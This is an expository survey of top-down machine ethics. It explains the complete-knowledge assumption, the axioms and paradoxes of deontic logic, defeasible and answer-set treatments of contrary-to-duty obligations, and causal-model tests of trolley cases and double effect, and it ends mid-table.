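# Top-down machine ethics: moral principles in formal logic and the assumption of complete knowledge

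## What top-down machine ethics is and what it assumes

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. In top-down machine ethics, people state moral principles in advance and write them in a formal language, usually a logic, and a program works out which actions the principles allow. For example, a hospital robot might check each possible answer to a patient's question against a rule that forbids deceiving patients. Because the principles are readable statements in the program, an engineer can trace a verdict back to the ones that produced it. But the quality of the verdict depends on what the engineers wrote down, and in the basic designs it is reliable only if they wrote down everything that matters, a requirement called the complete-knowledge assumption.

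*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) distinguishes machine ethics, which concerns what machines do, from computer ethics, which concerns what people do with computers. Machine ethics also differs from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. According to *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (Vishwanath and Slavkovik, 2025), the difference lies largely in where the standard for a system's behavior comes from, with machine ethicists mostly starting from moral philosophy and alignment researchers from human feedback and shared values. Usage varies, however, and the handbook chapter *Artificial moral agents* calls the engineering project "artificial morality" and reserves "machine ethics" for the branch of philosophy that examines it.

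### Explicit ethical agents

Machine ethicists usually describe their goal using four kinds of agent that the philosopher James Moor distinguished in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). An ethical-impact agent merely has morally significant effects, as a watch does when it helps its owner arrive on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into its design. For example, a cash machine pays out the right sum, although nothing in its program represents honesty. An explicit ethical agent works from general principles, applies them to the situation at hand and can resolve conflicts between them. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Moor recommended that researchers aim for explicit agents, since full ones may never exist and implicit ones are too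 modest a goal.

The line between implicit and explicit ethical agents is disputed. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) objected in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* that Moor's test requires inspecting a program's internal logic, which is impractical for complex and opaque systems. They proposed a test that outside observers can apply, in which an agent is explicit only if a theory of ethical action predicts its behaviour better than any rival theory but nobody can guarantee that it will always comply. A machine that is given numbers for possible outcomes and picks the highest total is therefore implicit, as is one whose compliance can be proved. They class as implicit, for example, a system by Dennis and colleagues (2016) that ranks an unmanned aircraft's rules about avoiding collisions with people, hardware and other aircraft. Surveys of the field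 list the same system among explicitly ethical machines. In Moor's sense, which remains the common one, a program that stores its moral principles as statements and reasons from them is explicit, however predictable it is.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) divides the ways of building artificial moral agents into three, and later surveys have largely kept this division. In a top-down design, the designer encodes principles before the machine starts its task. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns acceptable behaviour from examples or rewards that the designer supplies, much as a young child learns ethics from the people around it without any explicit theory. A hybrid design does some of both. One example is MedEthEx, an adviser for health workers, which Anderson and colleagues (2006) based on four established principles of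 biomedical ethics. An ethicist supplied solved cases, and a learning program inferred from them how the principles weigh against one another.

Vishwanath and Slavkovik note that rules cannot cover every possible scenario, while the designers of a learning machine have little control over what it learns. Colin Allen, interviewed in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), thought that moral agency draws on both approaches, often at different speeds. He said that people can ask some questions before they act and must return to others afterwards.

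Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a system is top-down or bottom-up. SIROCCO, a program by McLaren (2003), matches a new case in engineering ethics to past cases and to professional codes. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, classed it as top-down, but Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, classed it as bottom-up. Top-down work also doesn't have to use logic, and some designers give each action a numerical score instead.

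Top-down designers usually take their principles from one of three families of moral theory. Consequentialism holds that the right action is the one with the best consequences, typically for everyone's well-being. Deontology holds that an action is right if it conforms to the relevant moral rules or duties. Virtue ethics holds that the right action is what a person of good character would do. Tolmeijer and colleagues illustrate the three with a woman who steps in when teenagers harass an old man on the subway. A consequentialist approves because she spares him pain that outweighs the teenagers' amusement, a deontologist because she has a duty to help people in distress, and a virtue ethicist because she shows courage and benevolence.

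Although the theories agree about the subway, a programmer needs different things to implement each one. Consequentialism requires a forecast of outcomes and a scale for valuing them, while deontology requires a list of rules. Virtue ethics requires some account of character, which is much harder to encode. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no system based purely on virtue ethics, though Zhong and colleagues report a rise in attempts since. Moral particularists, who deny that right action depends on a stock of general principles, would reject the top-down starting point altogether.

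### Facts, rules and derivations

A fact, in the sense that matters here, is a statement about a particular case that the program takes as true. A rule is a conditional: if certain conditions hold, then something else holds too. A derivation is a chain of steps from facts and rules to a new statement, in which each step applies a rule whose conditions the earlier lines already meet. A single step is enough for this example:

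- Rule: If an action deceives a patient, that action is forbidden.
- Fact: Telling Ms Lee, a patient, that her sedative is a vitamin deceives her.
- Conclusion: Telling Ms Lee that her sedative is a vitamin is forbidden.

In logical notation the rule is ∀a ∀p ((Patient(p) ∧ Deceives(a, p)) → Forbidden(a)), which means that for every a and every p, if p is a patient and a deceives p, then a is forbidden. To apply the rule, the program substitutes the vitamin story for a and Ms Lee for p, finds both conditions among its facts, and adds the conclusion that the vitamin story is forbidden. The facts and rules together make up the knowledge base, and the program that searches for derivations is called an automated reasoner.

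Finding a proof is harder than checking one. Bringsjord and Taylor (2012) developed a logic for a war-fighting robot that takes its commands from God. Their software, according to Zhong and colleagues, could check proofs but not discover them, and a robot would have to discover a proof to answer a question such as whether it may destroy a particular building.

A valid derivation guarantees only that the conclusion is true if the facts and rules are true. The reasoner does not check whether they are true. If Ms Lee's tablet is actually a vitamin, the second line of the example is false, but the reasoner will still derive the prohibition.

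### From a situation to a set of permitted actions

Most top-down systems follow roughly the same sequence. They start with a description of the situation that covers who is present, which actions are available and what each would bring about. The reasoner combines this description with the encoded principles and tests each action. A person or another part of the software then chooses among the actions that pass, on ordinary grounds such as speed or cost. Some programs rank the options instead, and about 15% of the papers that Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed describe systems that only judge actions and leave the acting to a human.

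Suppose the hospital robot can tell Ms Lee that the tablet is a vitamin, tell her the truth, or say nothing. The rule forbids the first option. The system permits the other two because nothing in its knowledge base rules them out. This is a form of closed-world reasoning, the convention that whatever a system cannot derive is false.

Most machines in the same review needed a person to prepare their input before the reasoner started. Only 27% processed it automatically, and 36% took in cases already written in logic. In those systems, somebody has already decided which people, actions and effects belong in the description, and that decision may settle the moral question before the system applies any principle.

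### The complete-knowledge assumption

In response to the worry that a machine without consciousness cannot do ethics, Moor argued that what matters is whether "the robot receives all of the necessary information" and processes it acceptably. This makes the problem look tractable, but it depends heavily on the robot receiving all of that information. For a top-down reasoner, the necessary information has four parts.

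The principles must be complete, covering every situation the machine will meet, and consistent, never making incompatible demands. Suppose a second rule obliges the robot to see that Ms Lee takes her sedative, and she will take it only if she thinks it is a vitamin. The rules now require the robot to tell her it is a vitamin and also forbid it. Designers can rank the rules or write in exceptions, but as Tolmeijer and colleagues point out, a rule that lists every exception becomes extremely long, and a ranking presupposes that the designers have identified all the relevant rules beforehand. A principle that looks sensible can also leave gaps or demand too much. The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Moor observed that a household robot that followed this literally might have to leave home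 to protect strangers, or block its owner's plans because they carried some risk.

The vocabulary must name every morally relevant feature, because a rule can use only the properties and relations that the designers have given a term, such as Deceives. If Ms Lee had asked the staff earlier in her illness to disguise her medicine should she ever begin to refuse it, many people would judge the vitamin story differently. A program with no term for earlier consent cannot represent that difference, and adding rules in the same vocabulary will not help. Zhong and colleagues count the need to encode all relevant information among the main hurdles for logic-based work, and add that people can only do it by hand, although language models can now take over part of the translation.

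The robot needs correct information about the present situation, such as that the tablet is a sedative and that the woman in the bed is Ms Lee. It also needs the background knowledge that people take for granted, such as that a sleeping patient has not heard the question. Moor thought the lack of such common-sense knowledge was probably the most serious objection to robot ethics, because computers work best in well-defined domains.

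Last, top-down machine ethics assumes that the consequences of actions are known. Consequentialist programs depend on this explicitly, but applying a duty often does too. For example, whether a statement deceives Ms Lee depends on whether she will believe it. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen and colleagues warned that some key principles may not be effectively computable because any action has essentially limitless consequences. One way around this is to specify the consequences in advance. Van Dang and colleagues (2017) built a home robot that decides whether to carry out a food order by consulting stored information about the family's health and scoring each option from −5 to 5 under each of Asimov's laws. If the stored information doesn't cover a dish's effects, the robot has no sound scores to add up.

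Getting one part right does little to help with the others. A robot with perfect sensors may still lack a term for consent, and it cannot work out what is in the tablet from a code of ethics, even a flawless one.

People do not have complete knowledge either, and Moor argued that a robot need not be perfect to be competent. It might do well enough in a limited set of situations, such as distributing relief supplies after a disaster. Allen and colleagues called the likely result a "bounded morality", in which the machine behaves inoffensively as long as each situation fits the constraints its designers predicted. The assumption of complete knowledge is therefore easier to defend in a narrower domain, but almost three quarters of the papers in the 2020 review propose methods that are not tied to any domain.

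### How far the field has got

Tolmeijer and colleagues note in their survey that a top-down system behaves predictably because it follows predetermined guidelines. Zhong and colleagues, in another survey, credit logic-based work with clarity and with verdicts that people can explain and trace, which matters when the right answer is controversial. They also find logic-based work inflexible. It does well in well-defined environments under specific assumptions, but they found few full implementations in real-life scenarios. Some authors stop at the formalisation and don't build a working system.

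| | Tolmeijer and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 49 papers describing implementations or designs detailed enough to implement | A representative selection, not an exhaustive one |
| Main approach | Mostly top-down; slightly under 25% hybrid | About 70% of work based on rules or consequences is top-down |
| Evaluation | Over half of all papers have none or only an informal one | Nearly 50% of top-down papers have none; most bottom-up papers have one |

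The 2020 figures are more informative because Tolmeijer and colleagues had excluded purely theoretical papers. Even in this favourable sample, researchers rarely published their code, and only about 35% of the machines explained their output. That percentage covers every kind of system, including learning machines, so it doesn't describe logic-based systems alone. It does suggest that builders often leave the promised explanations for later.

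The shortfall exists partly because there are no agreed benchmarks for moral behaviour and experts disagree about hard cases, so it is unclear what a system's answers should match. Zhong and colleagues also suspect that many authors have not implemented enough of their idea to test it. Authors often present a worked scenario instead, in which they write the facts, options and outcomes themselves and show that the program reaches the expected verdict. Such a scenario can reveal a faulty rule, but it cannot test the complete-knowledge assumption because the author has supplied everything the program needs.

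## Writing duties and permissions in deontic logic

In the rule that protects Ms Lee from deception, "forbidden" is an ordinary predicate, and the reasoner can derive from it only what the designers' rules support. Unless somebody adds a rule to prevent it, the program may list the same action as both forbidden and obligatory. Deontic logic builds in such connections by adding to ordinary logic operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, together with axioms that govern them.

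### The operators and their axioms

Write Op for "it is obligatory that p", where p is any statement, such as "Ms Lee gets her sedative at eight". With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the other notions follow from O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the usual definitions:

| Status of p | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted (Pp) | ¬O¬p | There is no duty to avoid p |
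| Forbidden (Fp) | O¬p | There is a duty to avoid p |
| Omissible | ¬Op | There is no duty to bring about p |
| Optional | ¬Op ∧ ¬O¬p | There is no duty either way |

On these definitions every statement is obligatory, optional or forbidden, but a robot may be unable to derive which from its knowledge base. The robot at Ms Lee's bedside treated whatever its rules did not forbid as permitted. In deontic logic, "p is permitted" is the statement ¬O¬p, and a robot cannot derive it merely by failing to derive O¬p, the statement that p is forbidden. A designer who wants the robot to treat an action as permitted whenever it cannot derive a prohibition has to add that convention separately.

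The best-known system, standard deontic logic, descends from one that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. It has three kinds of axiom and two rules of inference:

- Every tautology of ordinary propositional logic is an axiom.
- Axiom K is O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p ought to be, then q ought to be.
- Axiom D is Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
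- Modus ponens allows the step from p and p → q to q.
- Necessitation allows the step from "p is a theorem" to "Op is a theorem". It applies only to what logic alone can prove, so nobody can use it to argue that whatever happens ought to happen.

The system deliberately omits Op → p, because people break their obligations.

Logicians explain the meaning of O with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Relative to any given world, the acceptable worlds are those in which everything obligatory in the given world is true. Op is true if p holds in all the acceptable worlds, Pp if p holds in at least one, and Fp if p holds in none. The system requires at least one acceptable world, which implies axiom D. If Op and O¬p were both true, p and ¬p would both have to hold in that acceptable world, which is impossible.

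In this picture, a duty extends to whatever it logically implies. If q follows from p, then q holds in every acceptable world where p does, so Op implies Oq. Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that a duty to mail a letter then implies a duty to mail it or burn it. A robot that treated every derived duty as a separate goal could count burning the letter as a partial success. In Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox of 1958, Jones ought to help Smith, the victim of a robbery. "Jones helps Smith, whom someone robbed" implies "someone robbed Smith", so it seems that the robbery ought to have happened too. Some logicians give up this principle, while others defend it and blame the wording of the examples.

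### Chisholm's paradox

A contrary-to-duty obligation specifies what someone ought to do after a wrong, such as apologising for a broken promise or paying a fine for an overdue book. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in *Contrary-to-duty imperatives and deontic logic* (1963) that such obligations cause serious trouble for the standard system. In his example, g stands for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming":

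1. Jones ought to go. Og
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming. O(g → t)
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. ¬g → O¬t
4. Jones does not go. ¬g

Nothing about this situation is strange, and none of the sentences seems to follow from the others. But the standard axioms lead to a contradiction:

5. O(g → t) → (Og → Ot), which is an instance of axiom K
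6. Og → Ot, from 2 and 5
7. Ot, from 1 and 6
8. O¬t, from 3 and 4
9. Ot → ¬O¬t, which is an instance of axiom D
10. ¬O¬t, from 7 and 9, which contradicts 8

The translation puts O outside the conditional in line 2 and inside it in line 3. Treating the two alike removes the contradiction, but one of the sentences then follows trivially from another line. Suppose line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t). This already follows from Og, because Jones goes in every acceptable world and the condition "if he does not go" is never met. O(¬g → t) follows for the same reason, so the formula gives Jones no guidance on what to do if he stays at home. Suppose instead that line 2 becomes g → Ot. An ordinary logical conditional is true whenever its first part is false, so this follows from the fact that Jones does not go, and so does "if Jones goes, he ought to burn their house down".

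Dropping axiom D does not help much either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that the remaining axioms still imply both Ot and O¬t, and therefore that everything is both obligatory and forbidden.

The contradiction is dangerous for a machine that acts on what it can prove. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a robot whose knowledge base contained Chisholm's four sentences could prove that every action was permissible. The safeguard would therefore fail when something had already gone wrong. Bringsjord and colleagues recognised the problem and restated the paradox with a surgeon who fails to perform a lifesaving operation.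 They admitted that their method did not provide for situations where somebody has violated an obligation, and that robots will meet such situations because the humans they work with will sometimes fail in their duties.

### Conditional obligation

One repair is dyadic deontic logic, which expresses conditional duties with a two-place operator, O(q|p), instead of combining O and →. O(q|p) means "given p, it ought to be that q". The operator is defined by a ranking of worlds from better to worse, instead of a single division into acceptable and unacceptable ones. O(q|p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds among those where p holds. An unconditional duty Oq is a duty given any trivial truth, so it is true if q holds in the best worlds overall.

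Chisholm's sentences become Og, O(t|g), O(¬t|¬g) and ¬g. To see that they are consistent, rank the possibilities like this:

- Best: Jones goes and tells the neighbours.
- Next: Jones stays at home and tells them nothing.
- Worst: Jones goes without telling them, or says he is coming and stays at home.

Jones goes in the best world of all, so Og is true. In the best world where he goes, he tells them, so O(t|g) is true. In the best world where he stays at home, he keeps quiet, so O(¬t|¬g) is also true. He actually stays at home, but this doesn't change the ranking. The sentences are also independent, since swapping silence and false promises in the ranking of stay-at-home worlds would make O(¬t|¬g) false without affecting Og.

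Jones is sitting at home, but the logic still yields Ot, that he ought to tell the neighbours, because he tells them in the best world overall. The logic supports deontic detachment, the step from Op and O(q|p) to Oq. It does not support factual detachment, the step from p and O(q|p) to Oq, which would produce the more useful instruction O¬t. Accepting both kinds of detachment without restriction brings the contradiction back.

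Other logicians have kept factual detachment and given up deontic detachment. They treat a conditional duty as a compound, p ⇒ Oq, where ⇒ is a stronger conditional than →. This gives Jones the right instruction, but James Forrester's example of the gentle murder (1984) shows a problem. If Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. If he is going to kill her, factual detachment gives him a duty to kill her gently, even though he could still refrain from killing her. In *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, Loewer and Belzer judged that each of the two operators has its virtues but captures only part of what people mean by a conditional ought.

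A compromise is to allow factual detachment only when p is settled, meaning nobody can change it any more. Once it is too late for Jones to go, O(¬t|¬g) yields O¬t. The older duty to tell the neighbours must then lapse or change status, or the two would conflict. The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones (2002) handled this with separate operators for ideal and actual obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies their system to a person who has decided to break a promise to help a friend. The person's ideal obligation is to keep the promise and not apologise, but their actual obligation is to apologise. The encyclopedia's objection is that nobody can do both, so it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action.

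A robot could sensibly act on the actual obligation and log the ideal one as violated. But for Carmo and Jones, what counts as fixed depends partly on what the agent has decided, so a designer would have to prevent the robot from treating its own bad decision as a settled fact and moving on to the fallback duty. The robot would also need correct information about what people can still change.

### Defeasible rules with priorities

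The second repair changes how the reasoner uses rules. A defeasible rule normally holds, but a stronger rule can override its conclusion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has agreed to meet a friend for lunch but must rush a choking child to hospital. The duty to the child overrides the appointment, although the general rule about keeping appointments remains in force.

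A typical defeasible reasoner accepts a conclusion if some rule supports it and every applicable rule for the opposite conclusion loses to a stronger one. Here ⇒ marks a defeasible rule, and Chisholm's sentences become three rules and a fact:

- r1: ⇒ Og
- r2: Og ⇒ Ot
- r3: ¬g ⇒ O¬t
- Fact: ¬g
- Priority: r3 is stronger than r2

No rule opposes r1, so the reasoner accepts Og. That makes r2 applicable, while the fact that Jones stays at home makes r3 applicable. Since r3 is stronger, the reasoner concludes O¬t rather than Ot. Without the priority, a cautious reasoner would draw neither conclusion and leave Jones without instructions. The designer could also write r2 as g ⇒ Ot, which applies only if Jones goes, and the priority would then be unnecessary.

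In this version Og, Jones's duty to go, survives. The program also holds ¬g, so it can report that he violated the duty. The person who missed the lunch appointment, however, did nothing wrong, because a stronger duty defeated the duty to keep it. Deontic logicians broadly agree that breaking an obligation does not defeat it. Some defeasible systems also write the main duty and its fallback as a single chain, in which violating the first duty brings the next into force.

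Somebody must supply the priorities. In Chisholm's case there is a good reason for the ranking, because r3 deals with the situation Jones is actually in. Substantive moral duties that clash, such as honesty and kindness, are harder to rank. Computing what follows from the rules and priorities is easier. Governatori (2024), in *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*, implemented a logic of this family as a general program that takes the rules as data, and measured its performance on a recent set of benchmarks.

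### Horty's account of what an agent ought to do

Op means that p ought to be the case, without specifying who should bring it about. To write duties for a robot, designers also need to express what a particular agent ought to do. On a simple proposal known as the Meinong-Chisholm analysis, an agent ought to do something if it ought to be the case that the agent does it.

The philosopher John Horty argued that the Meinong-Chisholm analysis leads to bad advice when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose someone has $5 and can either keep it or gamble it and end up with $10 or nothing. If more money is better, the best world is the one where the person gambles and wins, so by this analysis the person ought to gamble. But nothing in the example favours gambling over keeping the money.

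Horty's alternative, developed in *Agency and obligation* and a 2001 book, compares actions instead of single worlds. Time branches into possible futures, and each available action rules out some and leaves others open. Every future has a value. One action is at least as good as another if, under any circumstances outside the agent's control, every future it leaves open is at least as good as every future the other leaves open. It dominates the other if it is at least as good and the reverse is not true. When the agent has finitely many available actions, it ought to see to it that p if every undominated action guarantees p.

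For the gambler, one action leads to $10 or $0 and the other to $5. Neither dominates, so there is no duty to gamble and no duty to refrain. The method does give verdicts in other cases. Suppose a medical robot can choose among three drugs:

- Drug A leads to full recovery or death.
- Drug B leads to partial recovery for certain.
- Drug C leads to partial recovery or death.

Drug B dominates drug C because no outcome of C is better than partial recovery and one is worse, so the robot ought not to give C. Neither A nor B is dominated, so the logic does not determine which of them the robot should give.

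That choice stays open even if drug A cures 999 patients in 1,000, because Horty's comparison uses no probabilities. It can still rule out clearly inferior actions, but it does not settle many cases where a doctor would have a firm opinion. It also requires a value for every future. The review of *Agency and Deontic Logic* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews called the book's utilitarian emphasis perhaps its main limitation. Other critics, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replied that the gambling argument may not apply to non-standard readings of O, and that similar puzzles arise where no agent is involved.

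### The hospital robots of Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello

Bringsjord and colleagues used a version of Horty's logic in a worked example of their method. The logician Yuko Murakami had given it a set of axioms and shown that a computer can always decide whether a formula is a theorem. The logic has one operator for "the agent sees to it that p" and another for "the agent ought to see to it that p".

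The example takes place in an intensive care unit. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs a very expensive drug. R1 could end the life support without authorisation so that five other people can receive the patient's organs, and R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money. Four ethical codes could govern the robots. J is a harsh utilitarian code, and O (here a code, not the operator) is closer to common sense. J* and O* extend J and O to the other robot.

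| Code | R1 and the life support | R2 and the pain drug | Can the prover derive the best outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | Ought to end it | No rule | No |
| J* | Ought to end it | Ought to delay it | No |
| O | No rule | Ought not to delay it | No |
| O* | Ought not to end it | Ought not to delay it | Yes |

The knowledge base also ranks the four possible outcomes. In the best, both patients get proper care. Delaying the drug is bad, ending life support is worse, and doing both is worst. For each code, the human overseers use the prover to check whether the best outcome follows.

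O* includes O, so R2 ought not to delay the drug, and O* adds that R1 ought not to end the life support. Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots carry out all "stringent" obligations, meaning those a robot is obliged to be obliged to meet. They leave it to a human working with the prover to show that the obligations in the codes are stringent. If they are, one patient stays on life support and the other gets the drug on time. This combination ranks best, so the overseers install O*.

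Code J fails because it requires the killing. Code O requires nothing bad, but it fails because it has no rule about life support, so the prover cannot rule out that R1 will end it. This is the kind of incompleteness that matters for top-down machine ethics. The query reveals it only because the designers had already listed ending life support among the possible actions and ranked its outcome. If they had forgotten a third harmful action, O* would still have passed the same test.

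Bringsjord and colleagues claimed that overseers could choose any moral theory, or mix several, and would have a proof that each of the robot's meaningful actions was at least permissible. They argued that a proof establishes how a robot will behave, whereas testing can only show that it behaved well in past trials. They chose a style of proof close to the way mathematicians reason, so that people could follow it. If the prover reached no verdict, the robot would stop and consult humans. They reported a working implementation of the example and expected a realistic knowledge base to hold no more than about four million formulas, which they thought provers could manage.

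As in other worked scenarios, the authors supplied everything the proof depends on: the codes, the list of actions, the ranking and the robots' obedience. Besides the problem of violated duties, they acknowledged a tension between expressive logics and fast reasoning, and they called the approach "impotent" where humans cannot formulate an ethical code. The logic of the hospital example could not express even Asimov's first law, because the law refers to all robots, all humans and all kinds of harm.

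Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) concluded in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that deontic logics suit law-like ethics, with well-defined permissions and prohibitions, but not consequentialist theories. Horty's logic is an exception because it ranks actions by the value of their outcomes. The conclusion does fit the hospital codes, where each duty is a fixed rule and outcomes matter only in choosing among the codes.

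### Deontic logic in answer set programming

More recent work translates deontic logic into answer set programming (ASP), in which a solver finds the consistent sets of conclusions that a program supports, called answer sets. In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) build their translation on the two kinds of negation in ASP. "-p" means that the program can establish that p is false, while "not p" means only that it cannot prove p.

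One approach treats a duty as a constraint on answer sets. Op becomes ":- not p", which makes the solver discard any answer set that lacks p. The constraint never adds p itself, so the program does not conclude that people do what they ought to do. The approach also responds to an old worry that norms cannot be premises in a logic because they are neither true nor false. A constraint does not have to be true or false, since an answer set only satisfies or violates it.

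An obligation that someone might break needs a more elaborate form. Chisholm's four sentences become:

```
-go :- not go, not -go.
:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
-go.
```

The first line derives "-go" if "-go" is absent. If Jones fails to go and nothing else in the program establishes "-go", the line makes its own condition false and the solver discards the answer set, so in effect Jones must go. Once the last line states as a fact that he does not go, the condition "not -go" fails and the first line has no effect. The third line still applies, so the program avoids contradiction and has only one acceptable answer set, in which Jones stays at home and does not tell the neighbours that he is coming.

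Gupta and colleagues say that the same technique resolves several other paradoxes:

| Puzzle | Treatment in ASP |
|---|---|
| Forrester's gentle murder | A killing switches off the ban on killing, and a constraint then requires it to be gentle |
| Sartre's dilemma: a man ought to join the French resistance and ought to stay with his mother | Each choice switches off the other duty, giving one answer set for each |
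| Kant's law: a debtor ought to repay $10 tonight but cannot | Being broke switches off the duty to pay |
| Ross's letter | The programmer has no factual basis for adding "or burn it" |
| Good Samaritan | If someone robs Smith, Jones must help him |

The last two are closer to dismissals than solutions. Under their general translation, a duty that Smith be both robbed and helped would still exclude every answer set in which Smith is not robbed. Only the conditional reading in the table avoids this, and a logician can adopt that reading without ASP.

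This treatment of broken duties is simple, and the solver can run it directly, but it doesn't give the main duty priority over the fallback. If the last line of the Chisholm program is removed and the solver considers every combination of going and telling, it finds two acceptable answer sets, as Gupta and colleagues report. In one, Jones goes and tells the neighbours; in the other, he does neither. The program gives no reason to prefer the first, although Jones has a duty to go. A robot that chose its actions from these answer sets could ignore its main duty as long as it met the fallback. Dyadic logic avoids this by ranking the first possibility higher. An ASP program could do the same with soft constraints, which Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) used to rank answer sets. Permissions are also a problem, because Pp becomes ":- -p". This excludes every answer set where p is definitely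 false, so the program cannot record that a patient who was permitted to leave chose to stay.

Their longest example, about a borrowed car, does record broken duties. Jones must return the car by noon with its battery about as full as before, and the program names each possible failure and lists what excuses it. When Jones falls ill at eight and returns the car at two in the afternoon, the solver reports a failure to return it by noon and prints the reasoning behind the report. The only listed excuses for lateness are illness and being unable to return the car at all. If Jones is late because of traffic, the constraint stays in force, so the program has no answer set and gives no advice about what he should do next.

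## Testing actions for consequences and double effect

Most moral principles, including many that deontologists defend, refer to the effects of actions. A robot's list of available actions may contain only movements, such as pulling a lever or pushing a cart, and whether pulling the lever violates a duty not to kill depends on what it causes. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) formalises a plain prohibition on killing as a rule that makes an action impermissible if a killing is among its consequences. To apply such a rule, a program needs a causal model, a formal statement of which actions and events bring about which results.

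The usual test cases are two trolley cases that Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) based on examples by Philippa Foot (1967). In both, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot escape. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the push case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man in front of it, which will kill him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, many people think that diverting the trolley is permissible and pushing the man is wrong, although each action kills one person and saves five.

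Pereira and Saptawijaya's early logic program for these cases (2007) has no causal model. One rule labels the killing in the push case intentional, another labels the killing in the switch case unintentional, and a third forbids intentional killing. In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015), Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia objected that the programmer has already made the moral judgment by writing these labels. The conditions of the push rule mention a human who stops the train and dies, but nothing in them shows that the killing is intentional. Each new variant of the story also needs its own labels.

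### A causal model of the trolley cases

A compact kind of causal model comes from HERA, a software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents" that Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) present in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*. Every variable in it is either true or false. A model consists of:

- the available actions, of which the agent performs exactly one
- the possible consequences
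- an equation for each consequence, which states when it comes about
- the intentions that go with each action
- a whole number for the value, or utility, of each action and consequence

For the switch case there are two equations, where ":=" means "is true exactly when":

```
one_dies := switch
five_die := not switch
```

Lindner and colleagues assign −1 to the death of the one person and −5 to the deaths of the five, and +1 and +5 to their survival. An agent who throws the switch intends to throw it and to save the five. In the model, the alternative of refraining is also an action, but has no effects of its own.

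Lindner and colleagues did not model the push case, but their notation extends to it easily:

```
man_dies := push
five_die := not man_dies
```

The values stay the same, and the agent again intends to save the five, but the equations differ. Throwing the switch causes the one death and the five survivals separately, whereas the push saves the five by killing the man.

These models do not represent background facts separately. The equation "five_die := not switch" is correct only if the trolley is moving, five people are in its path and they cannot get away. The modeller has to take all of this into account when writing the equation. The equations must not form a loop, so given the agent's action, the program can compute all the consequences in order.

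### The utilitarian test

HERA's utilitarian test permits an option if no alternative has a higher total utility. Let U(w) be the sum of the utilities of everything that happens or fails to happen under option w. Then w is permissible if U(w) ≥ U(w′) for every available option w′.

Throwing the switch has a total of −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining has a total of 1 − 5 = −4, so the test permits throwing the switch and forbids refraining. The totals for the push are also 4 and −4, so the test permits pushing the man and forbids leaving him alone. The equations are used only to determine who lives and who dies, and how the action leads to that outcome makes no difference.

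### The conditions of double effect

The doctrine of double effect does consider how an outcome is brought about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if they aim to save their own life and do not use excessive force. A modern example compares two bomber pilots. One attacks a military target and foresees that civilians will die, while the other kills civilians to break the enemy's will. Defenders of the doctrine hold that only the first pilot's action may be permissible, even if the same number of people die.

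Under Joseph Mangan's 1949 formulation of the doctrine of double effect, an act with both a good and a bad effect is permissible only if the act is good or at least indifferent, the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and there is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect. Zhong and colleagues report that many people regard the doctrine as a hybrid of deontology and consequentialism. The fourth condition requires weighing outcomes, but an action with an excellent outcome can still fail one of the others.

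To check whether one thing is a means to another, HERA uses but-for causation. Write c ⇝ d for "c is a but-for cause of d". This holds if c and d are both true, and d becomes false when the program sets c to false and leaves the equations for the other variables alone. A consequence of this kind is a direct consequence of the action if the action is its but-for cause. HERA divides Mangan's condition about intention into two, which gives five checks:

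| Condition | Formal check | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act is not bad in itself | The action's utility is at least 0 | Pass | Pass |
| The agent intends nothing bad | Everything intended has a utility of at least 0 | Pass | Pass |
| The agent intends something good | Some intended consequence has a utility above 0 | Pass | Pass |
| No harm is a means to a good | There are no c and d such that c ⇝ d, c has negative utility and d has positive utility | Pass | Fail |
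| The good outweighs the bad | The utilities of the direct consequences add up to more than 0 | Pass | Pass |

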